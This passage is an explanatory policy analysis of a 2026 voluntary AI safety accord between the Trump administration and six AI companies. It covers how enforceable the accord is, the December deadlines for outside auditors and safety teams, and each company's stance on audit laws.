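Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. No agency is responsible for checking compliance, and the text includes no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that broke the promise could conceivably face a claim that it had deceived its customers, but such a case would be hard to win because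 the accord doesn't define its main terms.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. The administration has also been in a legal fight with Anthropic, another signatory. Both facts make it awkward for the White House to enforce the accord alone, though the donation doesn't show that it would go easy on OpenAI.

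People at the signing disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". The text gives some support to Amodei's view, since the companies agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and to meet regularly to update their standards. They could use these meetings to define an independent auditor, although they would then be writing the rules for their own auditors.

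### The deadlines announced in December

On 3 December 2026 representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Afterwards the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. xAI's place in the list went to SpaceX, its parent company. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule:

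| Step each company agreed to take | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent board members to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

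The dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has no external auditor on 1 January, it will have missed a deadline it agreed to. But Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and receive its first report in 2028 without missing any of these deadlines.

The deadlines also come in an odd order. The auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, but the companies don't have to set minimum standards for those controls until a month after the hiring deadline. An auditor who started on 1 January might spend the first weeks waiting for criteria. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the lightest kind of frontier AI audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so most of the board committees will probably have no audit report to review at their first meeting.

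Some of the wording has also changed since September. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wrote that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The accord called for an "independent" auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, which is a more specific task. The accord's requirements still apply, and the shorter phrase may only be a summary. But if companies follow the December wording instead, they could feel free to hire a firm with other business interests in the company. Boards also "will aim" to meet by the end of January, so that date is only a target.

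The word "hire" in the December wording could matter for METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations. Read strictly, it might not cover an unpaid arrangement like the one between METR and Anthropic, while the accord's "partner with" plainly does. It would be a pity if a company replaced an unpaid evaluator with a paid one just to satisfy the text.

None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor for the accord by 6 December. Anthropic could propose METR or Accenture, and OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All were already at work or preparing to start, so both companies might meet the deadline by giving an existing partner a new task. The other four have less than a month to choose someone, agree on access and sign a confidentiality agreement, so they may well turn to the accounting or security firms they already use.

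The accord is separate from the government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that officials expected that scheme to resemble the evaluations they were already carrying out. A company that takes part in the government tests would still need an outside auditor or evaluator to keep its promise under the accord.

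### What the companies want from the law

OpenAI's stated position on audit laws has changed considerably. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which included annual audits, arguing mainly that the federal government should make such rules. It has since announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, presumably SB 813 and AB 1405. In June 2026 it also published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's central idea as a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

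At that point the Illinois bill had just passed the legislature and was waiting for the governor's signature. A federal law based on recent and pending state laws could therefore include annual audits, or only the disclosure rules that all three states share. The blueprint would lead to more outside review only if the law included the audits.

OpenAI can hire an auditor without a law requiring it. It may reasonably prefer a rule that also binds its competitors, but that argument is weaker for audits than for pausing development.

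Anthropic has usually been friendlier to legislation, though its record on audits is mixed. It gave the final version of SB 1047 cautious support, writing to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had removed the audit clause. Amodei went further in November 2026 and proposed that the law require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law would also help Anthropic commercially, because the company already has embedded evaluators and some of its rivals have none.

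Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body to test models. Zuckerberg's draft of the accord and Meta's refusal to sign the European code suggest that Meta favors a voluntary approach. But Meta has now promised to use an independent auditor or evaluator, so it would be harder for the company to argue that it could not comply with an audit law.

Congress had not passed a law requiring outside audits by early December 2026. The most prominent draft bill from the summer was the bipartisan Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A federal law could extend the Illinois audit requirement nationwide or override it with something weaker. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so the Illinois requirement could face a legal challenge before the first audits are due in 2028.
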